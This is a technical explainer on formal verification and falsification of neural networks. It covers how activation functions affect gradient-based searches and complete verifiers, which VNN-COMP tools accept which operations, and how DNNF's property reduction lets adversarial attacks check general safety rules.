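# Checking properties of neural networks: what gradient-based falsifiers and complete verifiers require of a network's activation functions

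## Networks, properties, and the two kinds of tool

Neural network verification checks whether a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input the rule covers. Testing cannot prove that it does. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which engineers had explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks take distances, angles and speeds as continuous quantities, so infinitely many untested inputs lie between any two of those encounters.

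Two kinds of program go further than a test suite. A falsifier searches for a single input that breaks the rule. A verifier can prove that no such input exists, and many verifiers also produce one when there is one. Whether either works on a particular network depends heavily on the network's activation function, which designers usually choose because it helps the network train well.

### What a network computes

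A feed-forward network is a chain of layers in which every neuron receives numbers only from the layer before. A hidden neuron, meaning one that belongs neither to the input layer nor to the output layer, works in two steps. It first forms a weighted sum of the incoming values v₁, …, vₙ:

z = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ + b

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs u plus a bias, z = w·u + b, called its pre-activation. Training has fixed the weights w and the bias b. The neuron then outputs a(z), where the activation function a is a nonlinear function of one number. The output layer often applies no activation function and outputs z directly. Feeding an input x through all the layers gives the network's output, N(x).

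Katz and colleagues trace the difficulty of proving anything about a network to its activation functions. Without them, a network of any depth is a single linear function, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Linear programming could then decide whether the network satisfies any given linear property. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) uses this fact to shrink networks that trigger bugs in verifiers. It replaces a layer's activation functions with linear functions, then multiplies the neighbouring weight matrices into one.

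### Three types of activation function

Three functions can stand for the types that matter here:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)
- Sign(z) = +1 if z ≥ 0, and −1 if z < 0

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is piecewise linear, meaning it consists of finitely many linear pieces. It equals 0 when its input z is negative and z otherwise. Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, and max-pooling, which takes the largest of several values, are also piecewise linear. Chaining piecewise linear functions gives another piecewise linear function, so a whole ReLU network is piecewise linear too, though it can have an enormous number of pieces.

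The sigmoid is smooth, meaning differentiable everywhere and curved. It rises from near 0 to near 1, and its slope at z is sigmoid(z) × (1 − sigmoid(z)). The slope peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and shrinks quickly toward zero on either side without reaching it. At z = 10 it is about 0.00005. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) lists tanh, GELU, Swish and softplus, all common in current networks, among the other functions that are smooth on the whole real line.

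Sign is piecewise constant, meaning it is flat on either side of a jump. Floor and rounding are also piecewise constant, but have more jumps. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines piecewise linear functions in a way that would include Sign, since a constant is a linear function with slope zero and the definition does not require the pieces to join up. Piecewise constant functions need a separate name because their zero slope gives a gradient-based search no direction to follow.

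All three appear in the benchmarks of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which runs verification tools on shared problems each year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include the ACAS Xu networks, which use ReLU; a detector of distribution shift that mixes ReLU with sigmoid; and traffic-sign classifiers built with Sign.

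### Differentiable almost everywhere

ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, with a corner at zero where it has no slope. Such a function is called differentiable almost everywhere, because the points without a slope together take up no length (or, with several inputs, no area or volume). For a neuron in the first hidden layer with non-zero weights, the inputs that land on the corner are those that satisfy w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 0 exactly. With two inputs, they form a line in a plane, and a point drawn at random from the plane has probability zero of landing on that line.

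A search occasionally lands on a corner, for instance if it starts from an input of all zeros, but this does little harm. Software that computes gradients assigns the corner a slope by convention, commonly 0, which is the slope of one of the two adjoining pieces, and the next step will usually move the input off the corner. The flat left half of ReLU is a bigger problem because a neuron whose pre-activation is well below zero contributes nothing to the gradient. If enough neurons are in that state, the search has no direction to follow.

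The sign function is also differentiable almost everywhere. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Being differentiable almost everywhere therefore doesn't establish that a network suits gradient methods, though it is often cited as reassurance that it does. The property means that a slope exists at almost every point, but that slope may be of no use.

### Properties and counterexamples

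A property ties a condition on inputs to a condition on outputs. In the form that Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, use, it reads:

for all x, if the input condition holds for x, then the output condition holds for N(x).

Many authors call the two conditions the precondition and the postcondition. The property concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, not how the network computes one from the other.

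The most common example is local robustness, which is defined for a classifier N, whose answer is the class with the largest output, and an input c that N classifies correctly. The input condition is that every coordinate of x lies within some small ε of the same coordinate of c. The output condition is that N gives x the same class as c. In Albarghouthi's example, c is a picture of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each a brightness between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1. The property then covers every picture that results from brightening or darkening each pixel by up to 0.1, independently of the others.

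ACAS Xu gives a different kind of example. Each of its networks scores five possible advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The input condition of the first property that Katz and colleagues checked is that the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. The output condition is that the score for "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre needed) is at most 1,500. This means the network should not give staying on course a very high score when the intruder is slow and distant.

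A counterexample is an input that meets the input condition and breaks the output condition. In a small example from Albarghouthi, the function is x + 1 and the property is that x ≤ 0.1 implies an output of at most 1. The input 0.1 yields 1.1, so it is a counterexample. A single counterexample shows that the property fails, but the network may not be at fault, because the property may have been a poor one. Katz and colleagues also checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever receive the worst score of the five under the same input condition as above, and found that it could in 35 of the 36 networks they examined. They later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far off.

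### What a falsifier and a verifier can establish

A falsifier can justify only two results: the property is violated, with a counterexample to show it, or the search found no counterexample. The second does not prove that the property holds, however long the search ran. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, nevertheless reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it finds contains no violation. It estimates this range by sampling inputs and refining the promising ones towards the network's extreme outputs. Its developer correctly describes such results as high-confidence but unsound, since the true range may extend beyond the one the search found.

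A verifier is sound if it never reports "holds" for a property that fails. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always correctly answers "holds" or "violated". SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the same competition, is incomplete. It runs a short gradient search, then computes bounds on the network's output, and answers "unknown" if the search finds nothing and the bounds are too loose to prove the property.

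Definitions of soundness and completeness vary. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm complete if it recognises every true property as true, so a program that answers "holds" to everything would be complete. Katz and colleagues apply soundness to both answers, so a wrong "violated" would also make an algorithm unsound. The condition "given enough time" matters too. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, is sound and complete in theory, but it proved the first ACAS Xu rule for only 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

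Curved functions called for a weaker notion. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, proposed one for solvers that look for numbers satisfying a formula; in verification the formula describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. A delta-complete solver chooses between two answers. "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution. "Delta-sat" means that a slightly loosened version of the formula has one, where loosening turns each equation f(x) = 0 into |f(x)| ≤ δ for some small positive δ that the user picks. (Inequalities first become equations with the help of an extra variable.)

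Suppose the property is that N(x) never exceeds some limit c. The solver looks for an x with N(x) > c. An answer of "unsat" proves the property. An answer of "delta-sat" guarantees only that some x has N(x) > c − δ, which may or may not violate the property. If the largest output lies between c − δ and c, both answers are correct, and the solver may return either. A delta-complete verifier is therefore complete except for cases within the chosen margin δ of the threshold. In those cases it may report a violation that doesn't exist, but it never misses a real one.

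The guarantee holds only if all variables range over bounded intervals and the functions can be computed to any desired precision, which for functions on the real numbers implies that they are continuous. ReLU and sigmoid meet the requirement on functions, but Sign does not because it jumps at zero. A formula can still define Sign by two separate cases, but the loosening then allows either value when the pre-activation is close to zero.

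Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no equally simple check for a claim that a property holds. When two tools disagree, the competition's rules, set out by Ladner and colleagues, therefore place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. Its answer is accepted only if it supplies a counterexample that passes the check.

### Single points and whole regions

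A gradient-based falsifier works on one input at a time. It computes the network's output and gradient at that input, moves the input slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and repeats. Each step depends only on the network's behavior at the current input, where the gradient must be nonzero and lead toward a violation.

Some falsifiers don't use gradients. SobolBox, for example, treats the network as a black box. But searching without gradients tends to be less effective as the number of inputs grows. Shriver and colleagues compared TensorFuzz, which generates inputs at random, with several gradient-based attacks. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, TensorFuzz found more violations than any other falsifier. On two networks that steer a self-driving car and have 30,000 inputs, it found none, while projected gradient descent found violations in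 73 of 100 problems. Shriver and colleagues conjecture that the size of the input space explains the difference, which is the obvious explanation, but they did not test it.

A verifier, by contrast, must account for every input in a region, and it cannot do this by evaluating points one at a time because there are infinitely many. It needs a description of the activation function over the whole interval in which the pre-activation can fall, in a form that its solver can handle. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, each of which a linear solver can treat exactly. The sigmoid is not straight on any interval, so verifiers usually use a relaxation, a pair of simpler bounds that enclose the curve. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) describes these bounds as two straight lines, one below the curve and one above, whose coefficients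 depend on the ends of the pre-activation interval. The gap between the lines introduces error, which the verifier has to reduce to reach a definite answer.

| Activation function | Slope at a single point | Description over an interval |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 above zero, 0 below | Two straight pieces, exact |
| Sigmoid | Positive everywhere, tiny far from zero | A curve, which straight lines can only enclose |
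| Sign | 0 wherever it exists | Two constants and a jump, exact |

Sigmoid therefore suits the falsifier but is difficult for the verifier. Sign has a simple exact description, but any search that relies on its slope fails. ReLU is workable for both, which largely explains why so many tools assume it. Even when a function can be described exactly, a given tool may not implement that description. Among the 2026 entrants, Bright supports only ReLU, while PyRAT lists ReLU, sigmoid and Floor.

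### A network small enough to follow by hand

The differences are easiest to see on a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

N(x) = a(x) + a(1 − x), for x from −1 to 2

The first neuron has pre-activation x and the second has pre-activation 1 − x. The output layer adds their results. Both pre-activations run over the same interval, from −1 to 2, and both cross zero on the way, the first at x = 0 and the second at x = 1. These are the only two inputs at which the ReLU version has a corner or the Sign version a jump. Setting a to each of the three functions in turn gives three networks with identical weights:

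| a | N(−1) | N(0.5) | N(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | 1.150 | 1.245 | 1.150 |
| Sign | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The sigmoid entry at x = −1, for example, is sigmoid(−1) + sigmoid(2), or 0.269 + 0.881. The first and last columns agree because exchanging x for 1 − x swaps the two neurons. The middle input gives the ReLU network its lowest output of the three and the other two networks their highest. A property might require N(x) to stay within a limit for every x from −1 to 2. The table covers only three of those inputs, so a search or a proof is needed to determine whether the output crosses the limit between them.

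## Finding which tools accept a network's operations

The network at the end of the last section contained only additions and one activation function, but a network exported from a training framework usually contains many more kinds of operation. A verifier needs a method of bounding or solving each one, and a single unsupported operation can stop it. The first step is therefore to list the operations in the network file and compare them with those each tool supports.

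### Listing the operations

Most verifiers read ONNX, the file format that VNN-COMP prescribes. An ONNX file stores a network as a graph in which every node is one operation with a named type, such as Gemm (a matrix multiplication plus a bias), Conv, Relu or Softmax. A few lines of Python produce the list: the onnx library loads the file, and each node in `model.graph.node` has an `op_type`. The types differ greatly in what they demand of a verifier:

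| Type of operation | Examples in ONNX | What a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Gemm, Conv, Add, AveragePool, BatchNormalization | Matrix arithmetic |
| Piecewise linear | Relu, LeakyRelu, MaxPool, Clip | A case for each piece |
| Smooth | Sigmoid, Tanh, Softmax, Sin | Bounds around a curve |
| Product of two computed values | Mul, MatMul | Bounds around a curved surface |
| Piecewise constant | Sign, Floor, Round | A case for each flat stretch |
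| Changing shape or path | If, Slice with computed limits | A graph that varies with the input |

Mul and normalisation can each be linear or nonlinear. Mul is linear when one factor is a stored constant, but not when both factors depend on the input, as in the attention layers of a transformer. Batch normalisation in a trained network is linear because it scales and shifts by fixed numbers. Layer normalisation is nonlinear because it computes the mean and spread of the current values and divides by the spread. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in its networks.

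The file may also contain operations that the trained network does not. In one competition benchmark, the trained network predicts settings for a power grid using only matrix multiplication and ReLU. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's property format could not express trigonometric functions, so the benchmark's proposers attached a second part to the network that computes how badly a prediction violates the grid's physical constraints. That part uses sigmoid, squares, sines and cosines, so a ReLU-only tool could accept the trained network but not the file.

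Many tools also restrict how operations can connect. A proposed benchmark of "two-level lattice" networks, which naturally have several parallel paths, stacks the paths into one fully connected network because many tools accept only that form. Only in 2026 did the nnenum team add some support for residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Agate, a new entrant that year, could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input.

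Learned database indexes were harder to support because they use one network's prediction to choose which of several other networks to run, and verifiers had no convenient way to handle that switch. The benchmark instead uses a single larger network. *NN4SysBench*, the suite from which these networks come, reports that existing verifiers had only limited support for networks used in computer systems, so it includes a version made compatible with those tools.

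### What seven tools accept

"Supports sigmoid" can mean that a tool runs on sigmoid networks, is sound on them, or is complete on them. A tool runs on a network if it can load the file and compute something about it, even if it always returns "unknown". The table below separates these three properties, using the developers' own descriptions in the competition reports. Marabou did not enter in 2025 or 2026, so its row follows König's (2025) Leiden doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, and later versions of Marabou may accept more.

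| Tool | Piecewise linear | Smooth | Piecewise constant | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | ReLU, max-pooling | Sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric | Sign (inferred) | By design | For piecewise linear networks |
| NeuralSAT | ReLU (inferred) | Sigmoid (inferred) | Not stated | By design | Not stated |
| PyRAT | ReLU | Sigmoid, softmax | Floor | Yes, including rounding errors on CPU | For ReLU networks (2025 claim) |
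| Marabou | ReLU, max-pooling | Sigmoid | Not stated | By design | For piecewise linear networks |
| nnenum | ReLU | None claimed | None claimed | By design | For ReLU networks |
| NNV | ReLU (inferred) | Sigmoid (inferred) | Not stated | Yes, except in its probabilistic mode | Where its exact analysis applies |
| CORA | ReLU (inferred) | Sigmoid (inferred) | Not stated | By design | Not stated |

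"Inferred" means that the developers do not name the function but entered the tool in a benchmark that needs it. For instance, the only network in the distribution-shift benchmark contains sigmoid. "Not stated" means that the tool may or may not accept the function.

"By design" means that the method would be sound if the computer made no errors. CORA, for example, computes a region that encloses every output the network can produce, so if nothing in that region violates the property, the property holds. Bugs and rounding can still break the guarantee, and tools have returned wrong answers in the competition. In 2026 PyRAT's developers claimed soundness under floating-point rounding only for runs on a CPU, although the tool also runs on GPUs. NNV also offers a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so a "holds" result from that method is not a proof.

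Claims of completeness need the most care because they may hold only for some activation functions. PyRAT's developers said in 2025 that the tool would always reach a true or false result on ReLU networks, given enough time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, but the developers' 2026 description omits it. The developers never extended the claim to sigmoid, softmax or Floor. König calls α,β-CROWN and Marabou complete without distinguishing between activation functions. He bases the label for α,β-CROWN on a branch-and-bound framework that its inventors presented as a method for piecewise linear networks. A tool can in principle solve every piece of a ReLU network, but splitting a sigmoid's input interval never makes the lines that enclose the curve exact, so a case close enough to the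 threshold can stay undecided.

Completeness can also depend on a tool's settings. NNV, for example, is incomplete without its exact analysis step. Its developers describe a sequence for the 2026 competition that uses sampled inputs, then approximate bounds, then exact analysis where possible. But the strategy in NNV's documentation, *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP*, consists of 100 random samples followed by an approximate analysis, with alternative linear-programming solvers as a fallback.

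The inferred entries are uncertain because a team may enter a benchmark without being able to process every network in it. The nnenum team describes its tool as a verifier for ReLU networks, yet entered a benchmark that includes vision transformers. The teams' lists of benchmarks aren't fully reliable either. PyRAT's developers reported entering every benchmark in 2025, but the organisers counted 15 of the 16 in the regular track. CORA's developers listed nine, but the organisers counted 14.

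The only dependable way to check whether a tool accepts a network is to run it on the network's file, with a short time limit. SuperSimple is a convenient first try because it needs no licence and runs on an ordinary CPU. It uses auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN, so a file that fails in SuperSimple will probably cause trouble in α,β-CROWN too. Licences can also limit the choice. NNV and CORA need MATLAB, NeuralSAT needs the commercial solver Gurobi, and α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi for some problems. PyRAT is closed source, with a free licence for academic research.

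Among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck second, PyRAT third, NeuralSAT fourth, NNV fifth, CORA sixth and nnenum eleventh. Vibecheck is a new tool that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant and entered in every benchmark. Their description mentions relaxations for ReLU but does not list the other functions Vibecheck accepts.

### What the competition tests

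The VNN-COMP organisers remarked on the competition's 2025 website that many approaches support ReLU but relatively few support activation functions such as tanh. The benchmarks reflect this. By a count from Kaulen and colleagues' overview table, 12 of the 16 regular-track benchmarks in 2025 are purely piecewise linear, compared with 4 of the 9 in the extended track. The four exceptions in the regular track contain sigmoid activations or vision transformers. The five in the extended track include the traffic-sign classifiers, the power-grid networks and a benchmark made up entirely of vision transformers.

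The tool teams vote on which track each benchmark enters. The regular track requires votes from at least half of the teams, while the extended track requires only one vote. The organisers score both tracks, but the 2025 report's overall ranking covers only the regular one.

This gives teams a reason to favour operations that their tools already support. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, the others receive a proportional share, and a tool that cannot process a benchmark receives nothing. In 2025 nnenum took part in 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks, so it could have scored at most 1,100 of the possible 1,600 points. It scored 740, while α,β-CROWN scored 1,567. If half of the tools handled only ReLU, their teams could fall up to 100 points behind their rivals on each sigmoid benchmark in the regular track. Teams may vote with this in mind, but that is an inference from the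 scoring rules. They may also reject a benchmark because it is too easy, too hard or of little interest.

The same rule produced a larger and more varied regular track in 2026. Seven of its 24 benchmarks came from the previous year's extended track, and four of those seven are not piecewise linear: the power-grid networks, the vision transformers, the traffic-sign classifiers and YOLO, an object detector that uses sigmoid. (One overview table in the 2026 report still shows the old tracks.) If the convolutional classifiers in one new benchmark use ReLU, as such networks usually do, about 16 of the 24 benchmarks are purely piecewise linear. That is two thirds, down from three quarters. The rule seems to delay new operations until enough teams are willing to compete on them, rather than keep them out permanently.

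The eight regular benchmarks that are not purely piecewise linear contain 733 of the track's 3,373 individual problems, or 22 percent, and some of those 733 concern networks that use only ReLU. But every benchmark has equal weight in the final score, so the 45 traffic-sign problems together count as much as the 1,080 sentence-classification problems.

Proposers also simplify networks before submitting them. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads. The YOLO benchmark replaces the detector's main image-processing network with a much smaller one. A benchmark about the stability of a flying robot replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so that ReLU is the only nonlinear function present. Solving the YOLO benchmark therefore doesn't show that a tool can process the YOLO detector an engineer would deploy.

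### A comparison by accepted operations

Competition scores come from tools that their developers configured for the benchmarks. König instead ran each tool with its default settings, as a user might. The study covered 79 image classifiers from the verification literature, 38 trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 41 on MNIST (handwritten digits). For each network, König selected 100 images and checked local robustness with ε = 0.012. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

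König sorted the networks by the operations they contain and ran a verifier only on the groups it could process. There were eight verifiers, five running on CPUs and three on GPUs:

| Network type | Networks (MNIST + CIFAR) | CPU tools that accept it | GPU tools that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 + 25 | 5 | 3 |
| ReLU with max-pooling | 4 + 1 | 1 (Marabou) | 3 |
| Sigmoid | 6 + 6 | 2 (Marabou, VeriNet) | 2 (α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB) |
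| Tanh | 6 + 6 | 1 (VeriNet) | 2 (α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB) |

All eight tools accept plain ReLU networks. Four accept ReLU networks with max-pooling, and three accept networks that use tanh instead of ReLU. König excluded networks with binary weights or activations, so the comparison does not cover the Sign activation function.

A tool that accepted a network's operations could still fail to solve problems on that network. Marabou was the only CPU tool that could process max-pooling, and it solved 5 of 400 MNIST problems and none of the 100 CIFAR problems. On sigmoid networks, the CPU tools together solved 581 of 600 MNIST problems and none of 600 CIFAR problems, while the GPU tools together solved 307 and 547, respectively. A user with a sigmoid network would therefore do well to try both kinds of tool before concluding that verification is infeasible.

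A problem counts as solved whether the tool proves robustness or reports a violation, so a high number of solved problems may include few proofs. Most CIFAR answers were violations. The GPU tools solved 497 of the 600 CIFAR problems with tanh networks but proved robustness in only three. For CIFAR networks with ReLU, 102 of the 2,364 solved problems were proofs. On MNIST, by contrast, 2,180 of the 2,308 solved ReLU problems were proofs. The exact split is slightly uncertain because some of the verifiers do not return counterexamples by default.

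Tools that accept the same operations can still succeed on different problems. At least one of the five CPU tools solved 1,913 of the 2,500 MNIST problems with ReLU networks, but only 42 were solved by all five. König concludes that the leading verifiers complement one another, which is a good reason to consider more than one. The study chose its verifiers largely from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, so its counts are weak evidence of how current versions would perform. It still shows how much the choice of tools narrows when a network uses activation functions other than ReLU.

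### The size of the networks

Even if a tool accepts every operation in a network, the network may be too large for it to check. The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that uses convolution, ReLU and max-pooling. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,270 times as many, and developers have since released larger models.

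The gap is wider for networks built from the same operations as a language model. The networks in the vision-transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters, less than a two-millionth of GPT-3's total. An image-generation benchmark includes some vision transformers and has networks of up to 68 million parameters, but its properties let only five input numbers vary. A property with few varying inputs can be much easier to prove, because the verifier can divide the input region into small parts. VGGNet16's properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

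The competition has a language benchmark, safeNLP, which includes questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small ReLU network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network, not the language model. A proof covers every list within a given box, but a rephrased sentence may produce a list outside it.

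## Writing the property in a form the tools accept

A tool that accepts every operation in a network may still reject the property. Adversarial attacks, which make up most gradient-based falsifiers, look only for violations of robustness. Verifiers accept a wider range of properties, but many read them from files in the VNN-LIB format, which cannot express functions such as sine. In both cases, the usual remedy is to move part of the property into the network.

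### Why an attack cannot take a safety rule

An adversarial attack takes a classifier and an input and searches for a small change to the input that changes the predicted class. It succeeds when another class has the largest output, and it derives its search direction from the same comparison of class scores.

Shriver and colleagues illustrate the limit with DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. Its input is a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, so it has 40,000 input values, each between 0 and 1. It has two outputs, a steering angle S and a probability P that the drone is about to hit something. A sensible safety rule is that the drone should not turn sharply when the way ahead is clear:

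for every image, if P ≤ 0.1, then −5° ≤ S ≤ 5°.

The two outputs are an angle and a probability, not class scores. An attack on the unchanged network would try to change which number is larger, but the rule doesn't depend on that comparison. The rule also covers every possible image, whereas an attack normally stays close to one given image.

Fuzzing, which generates random inputs and checks the outputs, does not depend on classes. But for each new type of property, the user must supply a function that detects violations, and usually another that determines how to alter the inputs.

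### Turning a rule into robustness problems

DNNF, the tool that Shriver and colleagues built, removes the limit by rewriting the network and the property together, a method called property reduction. It produces one or more new networks, each with inputs between 0 and 1 and exactly two outputs. They all have the same property, that the first output must exceed the second for every input. An attack can treat such a network as a two-class classifier, with the classes "no violation" and "violation". The algorithm has five steps.

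**Negating the property** describes its counterexamples, because the negation of "if A, then B" is "A and not B". For DroNet, the negation is P ≤ 0.1, and either S < −5 or S > 5.

**Separate the cases.** The algorithm rewrites the negation in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or" in which each alternative is a set of inequalities joined by "and":

(P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5) or (P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5)

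Each alternative, or disjunct, becomes a separate problem, so the DroNet rule yields two. An input that satisfies either disjunct breaks the rule.

**The algorithm writes each disjunct as Ax ≤ b.** The vector x lists the network's outputs followed by its inputs, and each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one inequality. The algorithm moves variables to the left and constants to the right, then multiplies any > or ≥ inequality by −1, so S > 5 becomes −S < −5. It then replaces < with ≤ by lowering the constant to the next number the computer can represent, which in 32-bit arithmetic changes −5 to roughly −5.0000005. If we ignore that tiny change, the second disjunct is P ≤ 0.1 and −S ≤ −5, meaning that probability is at most 0.1 and steering is at least 5.

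The **prefix** is a linear layer added in front of the network that maps the range from 0 to 1 onto each input's actual range. If an input runs from l to u, the prefix computes l + (u − l)z from a new input z. The small network N(x) = a(x) + a(1 − x) from the first section takes inputs x between −1 and 2, so its prefix would compute 3z − 1. For DroNet, the prefix changes nothing because the pixel values already run from 0 to 1. Every input needs finite bounds because the formula uses both l and u.

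The algorithm adds a suffix to the network. It copies the original inputs past the network and places them beside the network's outputs, so the suffix can also check inequalities that involve inputs. The suffix has one hidden ReLU neuron for each remaining inequality. The neuron's weights are that inequality's row of A and its bias is the corresponding entry of −b, so it outputs the amount by which the inequality fails, or 0 if the inequality holds. The first of the two final outputs is the sum of these amounts, and the second is always 0.

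For the disjunct "probability at most 0.1 and steering at least 5", the first output is therefore

ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S)

which gives these values:

| P | S (degrees) | ReLU(P − 0.1) | ReLU(5 − S) | Suffix value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −8 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

In the first row the drone turns by 8 degrees, but the collision probability is 0.3, so the rule does not apply and the suffix value stays above zero. Only the third row is a violation of this problem. In the last row the drone also breaks the rule, by turning sharply the other way. That row is a violation of the other problem, whose suffix computes ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(S + 5) and gives 0 there.

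The suffix value can never be negative, and the second output is always 0, so every violation is a tie between the two outputs. Many classification routines break ties in favour of the first class. They would label every violation "no violation", and an attack that relied on one would never report success. The attack therefore has to check whether the first output is less than or equal to the second, which is how Shriver and colleagues defined a violation for the fuzzer in their study.

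### What the reduction preserves

Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds if and only if all the reduced problems hold. A counterexample to any one of them, after passing through the prefix, is a counterexample to the original. The reduction therefore suits verifiers as well as attacks. DNNV is a framework that runs several verifiers using a common property language. Its documentation page *Property Reduction* describes a version that leaves the input condition in the property and adds only the suffix. This version can also produce a property that requires the first output to stay above 0, for verifiers that take limits on outputs rather than classes.

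The proof depends on lowering the constant in a strict inequality. Floating-point arithmetic has a largest number below −5, but the real numbers, which many verifiers reason about, do not. A simple workaround is to keep the constant at −5. The reduced problem then treats a steering angle of exactly 5 degrees as a violation, although the rule allows it. A verifier's proof remains valid because it establishes slightly more than the rule requires, but a counterexample exactly on the limit has to be checked against the original rule.

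The number of reduced problems can also grow quickly. Suppose a property requires at least one of ten outputs to lie within its permitted range. Its negation is that all ten lie outside their ranges. Each can be either below or above, so the negation has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 disjuncts. An attack can stop at the first violation it finds, but a verifier must rule out all 1,024 disjuncts to prove the property.

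Finally, the copied inputs create a second path around the original network, and none of the four general-purpose verifiers that Shriver and colleagues tested could handle such a path. DNNV's version avoids the extra path for a rule like DroNet's, where the remaining inequalities concern only outputs.

### Using the suffix value as a distance

The ReLU suffix measures how far the outputs are from a violation. At P = 0.3 and S = 8 the value is 0.2, and if a change to the image lowers P to 0.25, the value falls to 0.15. An attack that tries to make the "violation" class win is thus trying to reduce this distance to zero. A suffix that output 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise would classify inputs just as accurately, but a gradient-based search could not use it because its slope would be zero almost everywhere, as with Sign. At S = 8, the ReLU suffix's neuron for the steering inequality outputs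 0 and has zero slope, so the search tries to lower only the collision probability unless steering falls below 5 degrees.

The suffix cannot cause the search to stall before it reaches a violation. The sum of the ReLU neurons is a convex function of the values the suffix receives, and a convex function can be flat only at its minimum. That minimum is 0 if some combination of values satisfies all the inequalities. If the search gets stuck above 0, the cause must be the shape of the original network or the edge of the permitted input region.

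The value adds quantities in different units, so it is not a geometric distance. Steering can miss its limit by many degrees, while a probability can exceed 0.1 by at most 0.9. A search that follows the gradient of the sum may therefore concentrate on steering and neglect the collision probability. If the angle were in radians, the same 5 degrees would be about 0.087 and the balance would be reversed. Dividing an inequality by a positive constant does not change which outputs satisfy it, so a user can rescale the inequalities to comparable sizes before running the reduction. The published algorithm uses the coefficients as the user wrote them. Even so, two of the attacks in the study found violations of all ten DroNet rules that Shriver and colleagues wrote in this style.

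### Which properties the reduction covers

The algorithm accepts any property built from linear inequalities over inputs and outputs using "and", "or" and "not". These include reachability properties, which limit output values, as the DroNet rule does, and differential properties, which compare networks. For example, to check that a compressed network N′ stays within ε of the original N, a user merges the two into one network with both sets of outputs. The negation of |N(x) − N′(x)| < ε then splits into two disjuncts, one for each sign of the difference.

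Shriver and colleagues report that the algorithm fully supports 16 of 17 existing benchmarks and 7 of 8 property types. The benchmark count is correct if we exclude the two benchmarks they created from the 19 in their overview table. The count of property types, however, includes those two. One of the seven supported types, differential properties over a network's whole input domain, appears only in one of the new benchmarks, so the existing benchmarks contain seven types, and the algorithm supports six of them.

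These figures are limited evidence about unusual properties, because about 92 percent of the 6,631 properties in the existing benchmarks, by a count from the same table, are robustness properties. An attack could have accepted most of those without any reduction. Shriver and colleagues also note how little variety the benchmarks offer.

The one unsupported benchmark concerns an adaptive cruise control system. Its property is temporal, meaning it describes the system's behavior over a series of time steps, and the network runs again at each step. Shriver and colleagues suggest unrolling the system, which would mean chaining copies of the network together, but leave this to future work. Nonlinear conditions are also unsupported. For example, "within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from this image" describes a ball, which no finite set of linear inequalities can represent exactly.

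Some properties are supported in theory but impractical to use. One of the existing benchmarks limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values in an image. Linear inequalities can express this limit, as Shriver and colleagues note, but if n values are free to change, the description needs 2ⁿ inequalities, one for each combination of signs. The images in this benchmark have 30,000 values. Extra variables would make the description much shorter, but the algorithm does not introduce any.

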